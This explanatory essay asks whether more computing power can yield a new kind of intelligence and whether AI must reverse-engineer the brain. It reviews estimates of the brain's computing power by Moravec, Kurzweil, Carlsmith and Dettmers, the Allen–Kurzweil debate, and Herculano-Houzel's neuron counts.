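# Whether more computing power can produce a new kind of intelligence, and whether AI must copy the brain

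## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Researchers in artificial intelligence have long disagreed about what a machine would need to think as well as a person. Some think a general learning method will acquire new kinds of ability if it is given enough computing power. Others think human-level thinking depends on particular designs that engineers can get only by reverse engineering the brain, which means using measurements of the brain to work out the principles by which it computes.

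In an interview with Brian O'Keefe for *Fortune*, published as *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (2013), the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that more of the same brain tissue can produce new abilities. He described the neocortex, the part of the brain that evolved with the mammals, as some 300 million copies of one module. Each module has roughly 100 neurons and learns to recognise a pattern, and all of them run the same algorithm. *Homo sapiens* evolved with more neocortex, and Kurzweil said it was "this additional quantity, which made this qualitative leap possible", referring to language, art and science. He expected another leap when extra modules, running on remote computers, were linked to human brains in the 2030s, although he also expected a working artificial brain by 2029.

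The claim about human evolution and the prediction about computers could each be true without the other, but both rely on the idea that the neocortex is one module repeated many times. Kurzweil acknowledged that much of neuroscience assumes instead that different regions run different algorithms. In that case, "more neocortex" would not simply mean more copies of the same module. His own view combines copying the brain with scaling up, since he believed he had already worked out the brain's algorithm and needed only more of it.

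### What a change in kind can mean

A "qualitative leap" may mean a new ability, a sudden jump in a score, or a new internal mechanism. A child learning to add can show any one of these without the others, though people often treat them as the same thing.

A six-year-old who can count only to twenty cannot do 23 + 4. Over some months she learns the higher number words, and her marks on such sums rise steadily from zero. She has gained a new ability, though her marks never jumped and she still counts on from the larger number as she did before. Then her teacher sets a pass-or-fail speed test of twenty sums in two minutes. She gets a little quicker each week, fails for two months and then passes. The recorded result jumps, though she has learned no new arithmetic and works in the same way. Later she remembers that 7 + 8 is 15 instead of counting it out. Her answers stay the same, so only the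 mechanism is new. This switch is gradual because children keep their old strategies and change only how often they use each, as *Developmental brain dynamics of numerical and arithmetic abilities* describes.

Test scores and response times may not reveal a new mechanism. Adults answer 2 + 3 almost at once, and psychologists disagree about whether adults remember the answer or still count, very fast. *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* tests these two explanations with brain measurements. If people switch to memory, the brain regions that respond to the size of the numbers in young children should stop doing so in older ones. If they keep counting, the response should persist and might even grow. For very small sums, the response grew with age, which favours the counting explanation.

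Physics has clearer examples. When water boils, its density drops abruptly, yet McKenzie (2025) argues in *Emergence* that liquid and gas do not differ in kind, because water can change from one to the other without any abrupt step if its temperature and pressure change in the right way. Glasses, by contrast, acquire new properties gradually. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, found the same three meanings mixed together in writing about language models, which are programs that learn to predict the next word of a text. Some researchers meant sharp rises in accuracy, some meant abilities that nobody had trained for, and some meant internal models of the world. Krakauer and his co-authors would reserve "emergence" for cases where someone has looked inside the system and found a new, simpler organisation that explains what it does.

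The physicist Philip Anderson gave the general idea that size brings new properties its modern form. In *More Is Different* (1972), he accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could start from those laws and reconstruct how large collections of particles behave. He illustrated the effect of size with molecules. Ammonia is a pyramid of one nitrogen atom and three hydrogens, and the nitrogen moves through the triangle of hydrogens by quantum tunnelling, turning the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, inverts at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody has observed it inverting at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule of about forty atoms never inverts, so it stays left- or right-handed. The same laws govern all these molecules and the rate falls gradually with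 size, but the sugar has a lasting handedness that ammonia lacks.

Jason Wei and Rishi Bommasani cited Anderson's essay in Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022) when explaining "emergent abilities", their term for abilities that appear in larger language models but not in smaller ones. The essay supports Kurzweil less than its title suggests. Anderson warned that there might be no useful parallel between simple physical systems and biological or cultural ones, and he expected it to be nearly impossible to predict the whole from its parts. Making a system larger may therefore produce something new, but nobody can be sure it will be what they wanted.

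Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish crystals from learning systems. The order in a crystal comes from many simple parts interacting, whereas a brain or a trained network takes in large amounts of structure from its surroundings. A bigger model's new ability may therefore come from its extra training text, and anyone who attributes the ability to the model's size has to rule out this explanation.

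### Whether intelligence is an amount

Kurzweil's argument starts from a quantity of neocortex, which is easily confused with a quantity of intelligence. Some critics object that intelligence is not a quantity. In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, Joel Michell (1997) set out what makes an attribute a quantity. Its amounts must add, as lengths do. If one rod is exactly as long as two shorter rods laid end to end, it must still match them when they swap places. Given this structure, any length *a* has some ratio *r* to a unit length *b*, so that *a* = *r* × *b*, and measuring *a* means finding *r*. Experiments are needed to show whether an attribute has this structure, and Michell argued that psychologists since the nineteenth century had built their tests without checking.

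The essayist Mike Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, used this point to criticize the AI industry. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Under that formula, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. This is meaningful only if equal amounts of intelligence exist. IQ doesn't provide them, because it places a person relative to a reference group, and a score of 140 is not twice a score of 70. Brock draws a comparison with the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by hardness but doesn't measure how much harder one is than another. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

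The objection works against Altman's formula. It is weaker against the claim that more computing power brings new abilities, because testing that claim doesn't require a unit of intelligence. We can count neurons, arithmetic operations and words of training text, and check whether a machine does something it could not do before. Defining intelligence as doing more with less poses a harder problem. Krakauer and colleagues define it this way, and regard a calculator as capable but not intelligent. By that definition, a machine could keep gaining abilities by using more resources without becoming more intelligent.

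### How a neural network learns

Most of the machines in this dispute are artificial neural networks. A network has simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. Its output feeds units in the next layer. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and large models have billions of them. The architecture is the layout of units and connections, which is fixed before learning starts. The learning algorithm is the rule that changes the parameters.

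Training needs a number that measures how wrong the network is, called the loss. For a model that predicts the next word, the usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.3. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Suppose a network has a single parameter *w* and predicts *w* times its input. The input is 2, the right answer is 10, and *w* starts at 3. The prediction is 6, so the loss, here the squared error, is 16. The slope of the loss at that point is −16, so raising *w* will lower the loss. Raising *w* by 0.05 times the size of the slope takes it to 3.8, the prediction to 7.6 and the loss to 5.76. Training repeats this over many examples.

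With billions of parameters, it is difficult to find every slope without excessive computation. Backpropagation does it in one backward sweep, starting from the error at the output and using the chain rule of calculus to work out, layer by layer, how much each parameter contributed. Artificial networks, which were inspired by neurons, date from the 1940s, but backpropagation enabled networks of several layers to learn (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017, *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*). Simple objectives, such as making fewer classification errors, can produce rich internal representations without anyone specifying what the inner layers should represent. *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016) treats this as machine learning's main discovery, and much of the hope placed in scale depends on it.

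Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a pair of numbers, such as a multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six FLOP per parameter for each word or piece of a word it reads, two to make the prediction and four for the backward sweep. A model with one billion parameters that reads 20 billion pieces of text therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. FLOP per second measures a computer's speed, and a computer that sustained 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would finish this training in about 33 hours. A developer can spend extra compute on a larger network, on more text, or on longer calculation each time the finished model answers a question, and these uses may differ in their effects.

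### Three levels, and three ways to use the brain

"Copying the brain" is as loose a phrase as "qualitative leap". The usual way to make it precise comes from the neuroscientist David Marr's book *Vision* (1982), which distinguishes three levels at which one can understand a machine that processes information. Marr used a cash register as his example. The top level is what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds because buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, splitting them into two piles should not change the total, and a refund should cancel a purchase. Those conditions define addition. The middle level is the procedure, such as writing numbers in decimal digits, adding from the right and carrying. The bottom level is the hardware, which can vary. A child with a pencil may use the same procedure as the transistors in a cash register, and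 two programmers once built a computer that played noughts and crosses out of a wooden construction toy.

Marr thought the levels were only loosely coupled, with many options at each. He compared trying to understand perception by studying only neurons to trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers, which is hopeless without aerodynamics.

An engineer can draw on the brain at any of these levels. Copying its wiring belongs near the bottom. Marr counted a machine's layout as part of its hardware, but *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) argues for a separate level of architecture between procedure and physical material, and a wiring diagram fits better there. Copying the brain's learning rules, which govern how experience strengthens or weakens connections, belongs at the level of procedure. Borrowing a principle requires copying much less of the brain. In the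 training method called dropout, a random part of the network is switched off for each example, which helps the network handle data it has not seen. Its inventors took the idea from the randomness with which real neurons fire, without copying any of the brain's circuits.

Hassabis and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, recommended borrowing from the upper two levels and contrasted this with the Blue Brain Project, which tried to mimic neural circuits closely. Differences between brain and computer hardware give some support to their recommendation. Marr noted that a neuron has around ten thousand connections while a component in a conventional computer has only a few, so a procedure that suits a brain may suit a chip badly. He did not think this prevented computers from doing human tasks, since a serial machine can run any program written for a parallel one.

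A machine that matches people's behaviour matches them at the top level, but that alone doesn't show whether it uses the same procedure. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) reports this caution from linguists commenting on language models.

### What follows if scale is enough, and if it is not

If scale is enough to produce a new kind of intelligence, engineers don't need to reverse engineer the brain, though doing so could still save time. Hassabis and colleagues argue that the space of possible designs is vast and probably holds few that work, and that the human brain is the only existing proof that general intelligence is possible. This is a good reason to study brains, but it doesn't show that engineers must copy them. Hassabis and colleagues themselves call biological plausibility "a guide, not a strict requirement".

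In this dispute, "enough" means an amount of data and compute within reach. Neural networks can approximate any continuous function, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes, so in principle a large enough network could approximate almost any skill that consists of turning inputs into outputs. This result does not guarantee that training will find the right parameters, or that it will find them with the available data and compute.

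If scale is not enough, some design is missing, and it may come from neuroscience or from ordinary engineering. An early problem in neural networks shows how engineering can supply it. Suppose a unit switches on when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* is above zero, and it should do so only when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It must stay off when both are 0, so *b* cannot be above zero. It must switch on for either input alone, so *w*₁ + *b* and *w*₂ + *b* are both above zero. Adding these shows that *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* is greater than −*b*, which is at least zero. The unit therefore wrongly switches on when both inputs are 1. More data or compute cannot fix this, and neither can more units side by side, each taking the inputs directly. A second layer solves the problem, and backpropagation, a method based on calculus, can train it.

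If making models larger stopped improving them, that would show that they lacked something, but not that it could be found only in the brain. Proving that would also require ruling out the engineers' alternatives. Showing that copying the brain is unnecessary for a particular ability takes far less evidence, because a single machine that gained the ability and was built with little knowledge of the brain would prove it.

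## Forecasts from the brain's computing power

Long before such a machine existed, forecasters estimated how many operations per second could do the work of a human brain, then used the falling price of computing to predict when people could afford a computer that powerful. They needed to know only roughly how much computing the brain does, whereas an engineer would need to know far more to copy it. Even so, estimates run from about 10¹² to more than 10²¹ operations per second, mostly because forecasters disagree about how much of the activity in brain cells a computer has to reproduce.

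### Scaling up from a small part of the brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Hans Moravec (1998), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood the retina unusually well, and robot vision programs already did a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each carrying a signal about how light varies in one small patch of the image. Moravec counted each signal as one detection of an edge or a movement, and took the retina to process about ten images a second. Robot programs needed about 100 computer instructions per detection, so matching the retina would take 1,000,000 × 100 × 10, or 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching the whole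 brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

That last multiplication is the least reliable step. Moravec gave the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neurons instead of volume would have meant multiplying by only 1,000, for a result of 10¹². The computer scientist Ralph Merkle compared neuron counts in *Brain limits* and got a range of 10¹² to 10¹⁴. Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had also used neuron counts in an earlier estimate and got 10¹³.

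Moravec checked his figure against chess. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using special chips that did the work of about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second. This is roughly a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about that fraction of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because nobody had measured the fraction, and a tenth or a thousandth might have sounded just as plausible.

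Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second works out to 1,000 per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He admitted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. His figure was for efficient programs that do the job of a group of about a thousand neurons without imitating each one. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of it, but he doubted that anyone would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person. He thought machines that could do this would make economic sense at about $1,000, and extrapolated from a century of falling prices that they would reach that price in the 2020s.

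Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ calculations per second. He got the lower figure by scaling up from a part of the brain, as Moravec had done. The engineer Lloyd Watts had modelled the regions that locate the source of a sound, and estimated that 10¹¹ calculations per second would match human performance. These regions hold about a thousandth of the brain's neurons, so Kurzweil scaled the estimate up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain, then raised it to 10¹⁶ to be cautious. The higher figure was for a model detailed enough to reproduce a particular person's mind.

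Kurzweil used the lower figure for his forecasts, according to *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts. He put each human brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second and all living brains together, assuming ten billion people, at 10²⁶. He expected the computers built each year to match that total in the early 2030s and to reach a billion times that total in the mid-2040s.

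### Counting the signals between neurons

Scaling up from one region assumes that the rest of the brain is like it. For *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, mainly used a method that avoids this assumption. He consulted more than 30 experts and tried to add up the work that all the brain's cells do.

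Neurons send each other electrical pulses, or spikes, across junctions called synapses. The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Carlsmith thought the average neuron most plausibly fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses each second. He allowed 1 to 100 FLOP to calculate the effect of each spike on the receiving neuron, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. A neuron must also combine its inputs and either fire or stay silent. Carlsmith allowed 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP per second for this in each neuron, which again gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second across 10¹¹ neurons.

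Carlsmith expected learning to fit within the same range, partly because some of the changes that store memories happen more slowly than spikes, but he considered this a major uncertainty. Brain cells also communicate in other ways, such as slower chemical signals and local electric fields. He guessed that these add little to the total because they are slower, rarer or less precise than spikes. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough for a computer to do any task as well as a brain, given the right software. He put the chance that it would take more than 10²¹ FLOP per second at under 10%.

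Carlsmith looked only for an amount of calculation that would be enough to do what the brain does. Calling an amount "enough" is a weaker claim than calling it "equivalent" to the brain. He compared the problem to planning a bridge when only one bridge already crosses the river. Counting that bridge's bricks shows how many are enough, though a better design might need fewer. If the old bridge is made of steel, there is no clear answer to how many bricks it "equals". Brains and computers are also built differently, so it is similarly unclear how much calculation a brain "equals".

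Carlsmith also examined estimates based on vision, and thought Moravec had underestimated what the retina does. Besides detecting edges and movement, it anticipates motion, adapts to changes in lighting and signals when something expected fails to appear. Neural networks that predict the firing of retinal cells would need perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to cover the whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Carlsmith gave this estimate little weight because the researchers who built the networks had not shown that the networks needed so much computation.

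For the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes, he used a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. It takes about 10⁹ FLOP per image, so handling ten images a second, about as many as a person can recognise, takes 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. In his middle case, he supposed that matching human vision would take 100 times more, or 10¹² FLOP per second, and that this task used 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. Dividing 10¹² by those fractions of the brain gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. He called the assumed percentages "very made-up", so the result's agreement with his main estimate is only mild support for it.

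### How much a single neuron does

Differences in the assumed firing rate explain part of the gap between the estimates. With 10¹⁴ synapses, one spike per second and one FLOP per spike, the brain needs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers says Kurzweil used a rate of 200 spikes per second, which would raise this figure to 2 × 10¹⁶. Also allowing 100 FLOP per spike would raise it to 2 × 10¹⁸.

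In 2015 Dettmers himself proposed a much higher figure, 1.075 × 10²¹, because he thought a single neuron did far more than add up its inputs. A neuron receives most of its signals through extensions called dendrites. Experiments published in 2013 had indicated that dendrites produce electrical spikes of their own, which help the cell process information before the signals reach its centre. Dettmers therefore modelled each neuron as a small convolutional network, a type common in image recognition that applies the same small filter at many positions in its input. For the simplest cells he used a filter of 3 × 4 × 5 numbers, representing three branches on each of four dendrites over five time steps. For Purkinje cells, which have around 100,000 synapses each, he used a filter of 10 × 1,000 × 5.

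Purkinje cells are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that contains about three quarters of the brain's neurons. Dettmers attributed almost all of the brain's calculation to the cerebellum, although he wrote that the cerebrum carries out almost all the important functions. His total therefore depends heavily on a region he did not regard as the main source of intelligence. He considered the total a lower bound because he left out proteins, changes in gene activity and much else that goes on inside a neuron. Carlsmith noted that a 2020 neural network model of a single neuron, by Beniaguev and colleagues, could also imply about 10²¹ for the brain.

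The forecasts depend on whether a computer needs all this detail. Dettmers considered a comparison he associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, between birds, which fly in complicated ways, and aeroplanes, which need only a simple wing. He accepted that engineers need not copy everything, but asked how they should decide what to leave out. He expected little waste in the brain, because it uses so much energy that evolution would have removed anything unnecessary. Carlsmith drew the opposite lesson from evolution, which had to fit the brain into a skull, build it from a limited genome and modify old designs instead of starting afresh. He thought an engineer free of those limits might do the same work with less computing power.

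By Dettmers's figures, the fastest supercomputer would have had to double in speed 21 times to match a brain. He forecast that computers would catch up in 2037 if their speed doubled about every year, in 2053 if it doubled every 1.8 years, and in 2078 if it doubled every three years. His estimate of 10²¹ may yet prove right for simulating a brain in detail, but it was far too high for holding a conversation or proving a theorem, since programs now do both on much slower machines.

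### A lifetime of calculation

A computer that can run a trained system may be far too slow to train it. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives the example of an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. The fairest human counterpart to a training run is growing up and learning. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs about 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of thirty.

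Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At full speed, one chip would take about 16 years to do 10²⁴ FLOP, but developers use many thousands of chips at once. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, a language model released in July 2025. That training run was among the largest on record at the time. If Carlsmith's central figure is right, it used about 500 times the computation a human brain does in thirty years.

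| Estimate | Basis | Operations per second | Total over 10⁹ seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10¹⁴ | 10²³ |
| *The Singularity Is Near*, lower figure | Sound-processing regions, raised for caution | 10¹⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| Carlsmith, central judgement | Mainly signals between neurons | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| Carlsmith, main range | Signals between neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 10²² to 10²⁶ |
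| Dettmers | Each neuron as a small network | 10²¹ | 10³⁰ |

Grok 4's training used more computation than the lifetime total even at the top of Carlsmith's main range, but 2,000 times less than Dettmers's total. If Carlsmith is roughly right, a model trained on that scale has had more computation than any person, and whatever it still does worse than a thirty-year-old needs another explanation, such as its data or design. The comparison leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before birth, so it understates the computation behind a person's abilities. Machines also have an advantage over brains because a developer can train a system once and copy the result. Moravec foresaw this in 1997, when he imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, training programs for fleets of robots.

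The brain runs on about 20 watts, while a B200 chip draws up to 1,000 watts, or 50 times as much. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the chip performs twice as many, which makes the brain about 25 times as efficient. But if the brain performs only 10¹³, the chip is about four times as efficient as the brain. Claims that the brain is more efficient are therefore only as reliable as the estimates of its computing power.

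Physics also limits how much computing the brain's 20 watts can power. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits. Carlsmith calculated that an ideal computer running on the brain's power could manage about 10²¹ FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers, or about 10¹⁹ with present designs for multiplying circuits. The brain may compute in ways that erase fewer bits, so this limit doesn't strictly rule out higher estimates such as Dettmers's. Still, Carlsmith and most of the experts he asked about the limit expected the true requirement to be well below it.

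### Allen and Greaves against Kurzweil

All these forecasts leave open where the software will come from. Kurzweil expected a "singularity" around 2045, a point after which machines become so much more intelligent than people that nobody can foresee what follows. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves replied in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published in *Technology Review* in October 2011. They argued that faster computers would only run existing software faster, and that much more capable software would need a deep scientific understanding of human thought.

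Allen and Greaves considered three ways to get such software and thought all of them unlikely by 2045. Scientists could come to understand the brain in detail, they could duplicate a brain without fully understanding it, or engineers could build something equally capable from scratch. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out this reasoning as a formal argument.

Their main reason was what they called the "complexity brake", meaning that as scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress. In a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they wrote that evolution had shaped every structure in the brain for a particular job, whereas a computer consists of billions of identical transistors. Progress in brain science had also come in unpredictable bursts, such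 as the discovery that synapses can grow stronger with use, and showed no sign of accelerating exponentially.

Allen and Greaves thought the brake would also hinder attempts to duplicate a brain, since even a perfect scan would be useless to anyone who did not know how the scanned parts behave. They compared this to simulating a bird's flight using only a complete diagram of its anatomy. They also thought AI research was a long way from building intelligence from scratch, was not speeding up much, and would run into the same growing complexity.

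AI Impacts pointed out that they offered no measurements of progress in either brain science or AI, so readers could not tell whether slow progress would still be fast enough by 2045. The biologist PZ Myers had made the same complaint about Kurzweil in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010). Myers objected that Kurzweil predicted exponential growth in knowledge of the brain but never said how much scientists already knew or needed to know.

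Allen and Greaves objected that Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", his claim that information technology improves exponentially, was not a law of physics and would hold only until it stopped. In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen appeared not to have read his book. In passages reproduced in the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), he compared his law to the laws of thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of a single gas particle, but the gas as a whole behaves predictably, and he thought the same was true of many separate technology projects. The comparison is loose, because physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the motion of its particles, but nobody has derived Kurzweil's law from anything. He had better evidence in the history of computing. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, they switched to other components and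 computers kept improving.

He also denied wanting to simulate a whole brain without understanding it. He proposed studying how types of neurons work and how the brain's modules connect, then using the findings to improve AI.

### What the genome can tell an engineer

Kurzweil's most original argument was that the brain's design can't be as complicated as Allen and Greaves supposed, because it has to fit into the genome. Specifying where one connection leads means picking out one neuron among 10¹¹, which takes about 37 bits, so listing 10¹⁴ connections would take about 460 trillion bytes. The human genome has some 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, or about 750 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive, and in *One Half an Argument*, an earlier essay for Edge, Kurzweil put the useful part at 23 million bytes. In 2011 he said "tens of millions". The genome is too small to specify each connection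 separately, so he inferred that the brain must consist largely of repeated patterns, including about a billion pattern-recognising modules in the cortex. By 2013 he had cut the number of modules to 300 million.

Myers had already rejected this argument in 2010. He wrote that the genome starts a process of growth in which later interactions keep adding information, so the amount of information at the start doesn't limit the complexity of the result. He compared Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in an Intel processor and concludes that operating systems and computer games must be simple. He agreed that the cortex repeats similar elements in broad arrays, but argued that neurons of the same type differ in shape and connections, that the genome doesn't specify those differences, and that a brain built from identical copies wouldn't work.

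The two men were partly talking about different things, since Kurzweil was estimating how much design a newborn brain inherits, while Myers was describing the finished brain. Kurzweil agreed that experience adds a great deal more. He had also said in the Edge essay that the genome specifies processes that begin with randomness and then organise themselves, which is close to Myers's picture of development. Modern AI gives Kurzweil some support on the narrower point about inherited design, because a fairly short program can specify a language model's architecture and learning algorithm, while training sets the values of its billions of parameters.

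His argument is much weaker as a reason to expect success soon. A genome builds a brain only inside a living cell, with chemical machinery that interprets it and a body that grows around it. An engineer using the genome as a recipe would have to understand or simulate all of that. A short recipe can also be very hard to find, just as a twenty-character password is hard to guess even though it contains little information.

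### The forecasts fifteen years later

Hardware has come close to the forecasts. In 2020 Carlsmith listed a chip, the V100, that cost about $10,000 and performed up to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, Moravec's figure for a brain. Two years later Nvidia began selling a graphics card for gamers, the RTX 4090, with nearly the same speed for about $1,600, close to the $1,000 that Moravec had predicted for the 2020s. Dettmers reports that Kurzweil expected computing power to match the brain's by about 2020. That year the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost around $1 billion, reached 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, forty times Kurzweil's lower estimate of 10¹⁶. A hundred V100s could in theory have matched that estimate for about $1 million, but real machines also need enough memory and must move data quickly enough to keep their processors busy.

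Brain science did not keep pace. Carlsmith found in 2020 that researchers still could not reliably measure how a neuron turns its inputs into outputs while an animal is behaving. They often did not know what task a group of cells was performing, so they could not tell which of its biological details mattered. Kurzweil had predicted in 2010 that scientists would understand the brain's basic principles by 2030. Attempts to duplicate brains, including the Blue Brain Project's large simulations, have not produced a system that thinks like a person. Allen and Greaves's pessimism about understanding and duplicating the brain has held up well.

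Allen and Greaves were wrong about building capable software from scratch. Language models now write, program and reason, and later versions have solved open problems in mathematics. Their builders borrowed the general idea of a network of simple units from neuroscience, but had nothing like the scientific understanding of human thought that Allen and Greaves considered necessary. The blog post that reproduced the 2011 exchange had sided with Allen, and warned that imitating networks of neurons and then vastly enlarging the model would be a "dead end trap". Language models imitate neurons only very loosely, but their developers succeeded by vastly enlarging them.

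Allen and Greaves treated hardware and software as separate requirements, with scientists supplying the knowledge that programmers would turn into software. Training weakens that separation. As Carlsmith put it, training turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to write. The complexity brake slows people who must understand each part of a system before they can build it, but the developers of a language model don't need to understand what its individual parameters do. Moravec noticed early signs of this shift in the 1990s. When computers ran about 10 million instructions per second, programmers designed text-recognition software by hand. Once computers passed 100 million, programs appeared that learned unusual typefaces from examples, and the best of them soon learned everything that way.

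Kurzweil had hoped that discoveries about the brain would speed up AI. In the same reply to Allen, he acknowledged that much of the field had advanced "without significant insight" into how the brain does similar things.

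## The human brain as an enlarged primate brain

Kurzweil's claim that extra neocortex gave people language and science is partly about the number of cells, so neuroscientists can test part of it by counting. Until 2009, nobody had directly estimated how many neurons a whole human brain contains. Textbooks said 100 billion. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel recounts that she and a colleague asked senior researchers where that figure came from, and none could name an original source.

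### Counting neurons in dissolved brains

Researchers used to count neurons under a microscope in small samples of tissue and then scale up the counts. This works well only in regions where the cells are fairly uniform. Doing it for a whole large brain "would take forever", Herculano-Houzel wrote in Scientific American. In the 1970s some researchers proposed estimating the number of cells from the total DNA in a brain, since each brain cell has one nucleus containing a fixed amount of DNA. Herculano-Houzel decided to extract the nuclei instead.

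Her team preserves the brain chemically, cuts it into its main regions and grinds each region in a detergent solution. The detergent breaks the cells' outer membranes but leaves the nuclei whole, as *All brains are made of this* explains. The researchers then shake the liquid until the nuclei spread evenly, stain them with a dye and count them in a few small samples. A second stain picks out NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of most neurons but not in other cells. If one litre of liquid held 170 million nuclei per millilitre and half of them carried NeuN, the brain would have 85 billion neurons. Some types of neuron lack NeuN, but *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* treats them as too rare to affect the totals. The method destroys every connection in the brain, so it can't show how the neurons were wired together.

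Neuron counts made in this way averaged 86 billion in the brains of four men. About 16 billion of these neurons, or 19%, were in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer part of the brain. The cortex is mostly neocortex and makes up 82% of the brain's mass. Most of the other neurons were in the cerebellum.

The figure of 86 billion neurons is less certain than its popularity suggests. In *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024), the mathematician Alain Goriely calculated from a sample of four brains that the average probably lies between 73 and 99 billion. Another group used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and got an average of 67 billion, and nobody has explained the difference. *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies that found averages of 10, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons in the cortex.

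### How the human brain compares

Extra neurons take up far more space in a rodent's brain than in a monkey's. In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), Herculano-Houzel reported that brain mass in rodents grows roughly as the number of neurons raised to the power 1.5, because the neurons get bigger as they become more numerous. In primates the power is about 1. Having ten times as many neurons makes a rodent brain about 35 times as heavy, but a primate brain only 10 or 11 times as heavy. This is why the capybara, a giant rodent with a 75-gram brain, has fewer neurons than a capuchin monkey with a 52-gram brain.

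The human brain has about as many neurons as a primate brain of its size should have, and its cortex holds about the same share of them as in most other mammals. Anatomists had long considered the human brain exceptional because it is about seven times as heavy as they would expect in a mammal of human weight. Herculano-Houzel thinks this comparison with body weight is misleading. Capuchins have larger brains for their bodies than gorillas do, yet gorillas do better on cognitive tests. She suggests that the great apes have unusually large bodies, and that humans have very large but otherwise ordinary primate brains.

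People have about three times as many neurons as gorillas and orangutans, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, which puts those apes at around 30 billion. A chimpanzee's brain weighs about 400 grams, so the primate rule gives it somewhat more than 20 billion. Even Goriely's lowest estimate for people, 61 billion, is about twice the gorilla's total. A bigger brain may not have required many genetic changes. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor for the evolution* attributes the human brain's size mainly to continued growth at the foetal rate into infancy, after changes in the activity of a few regulatory genes. Getting enough energy to support it was harder, and *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that a shortage of energy keeps other apes from having more neurons.

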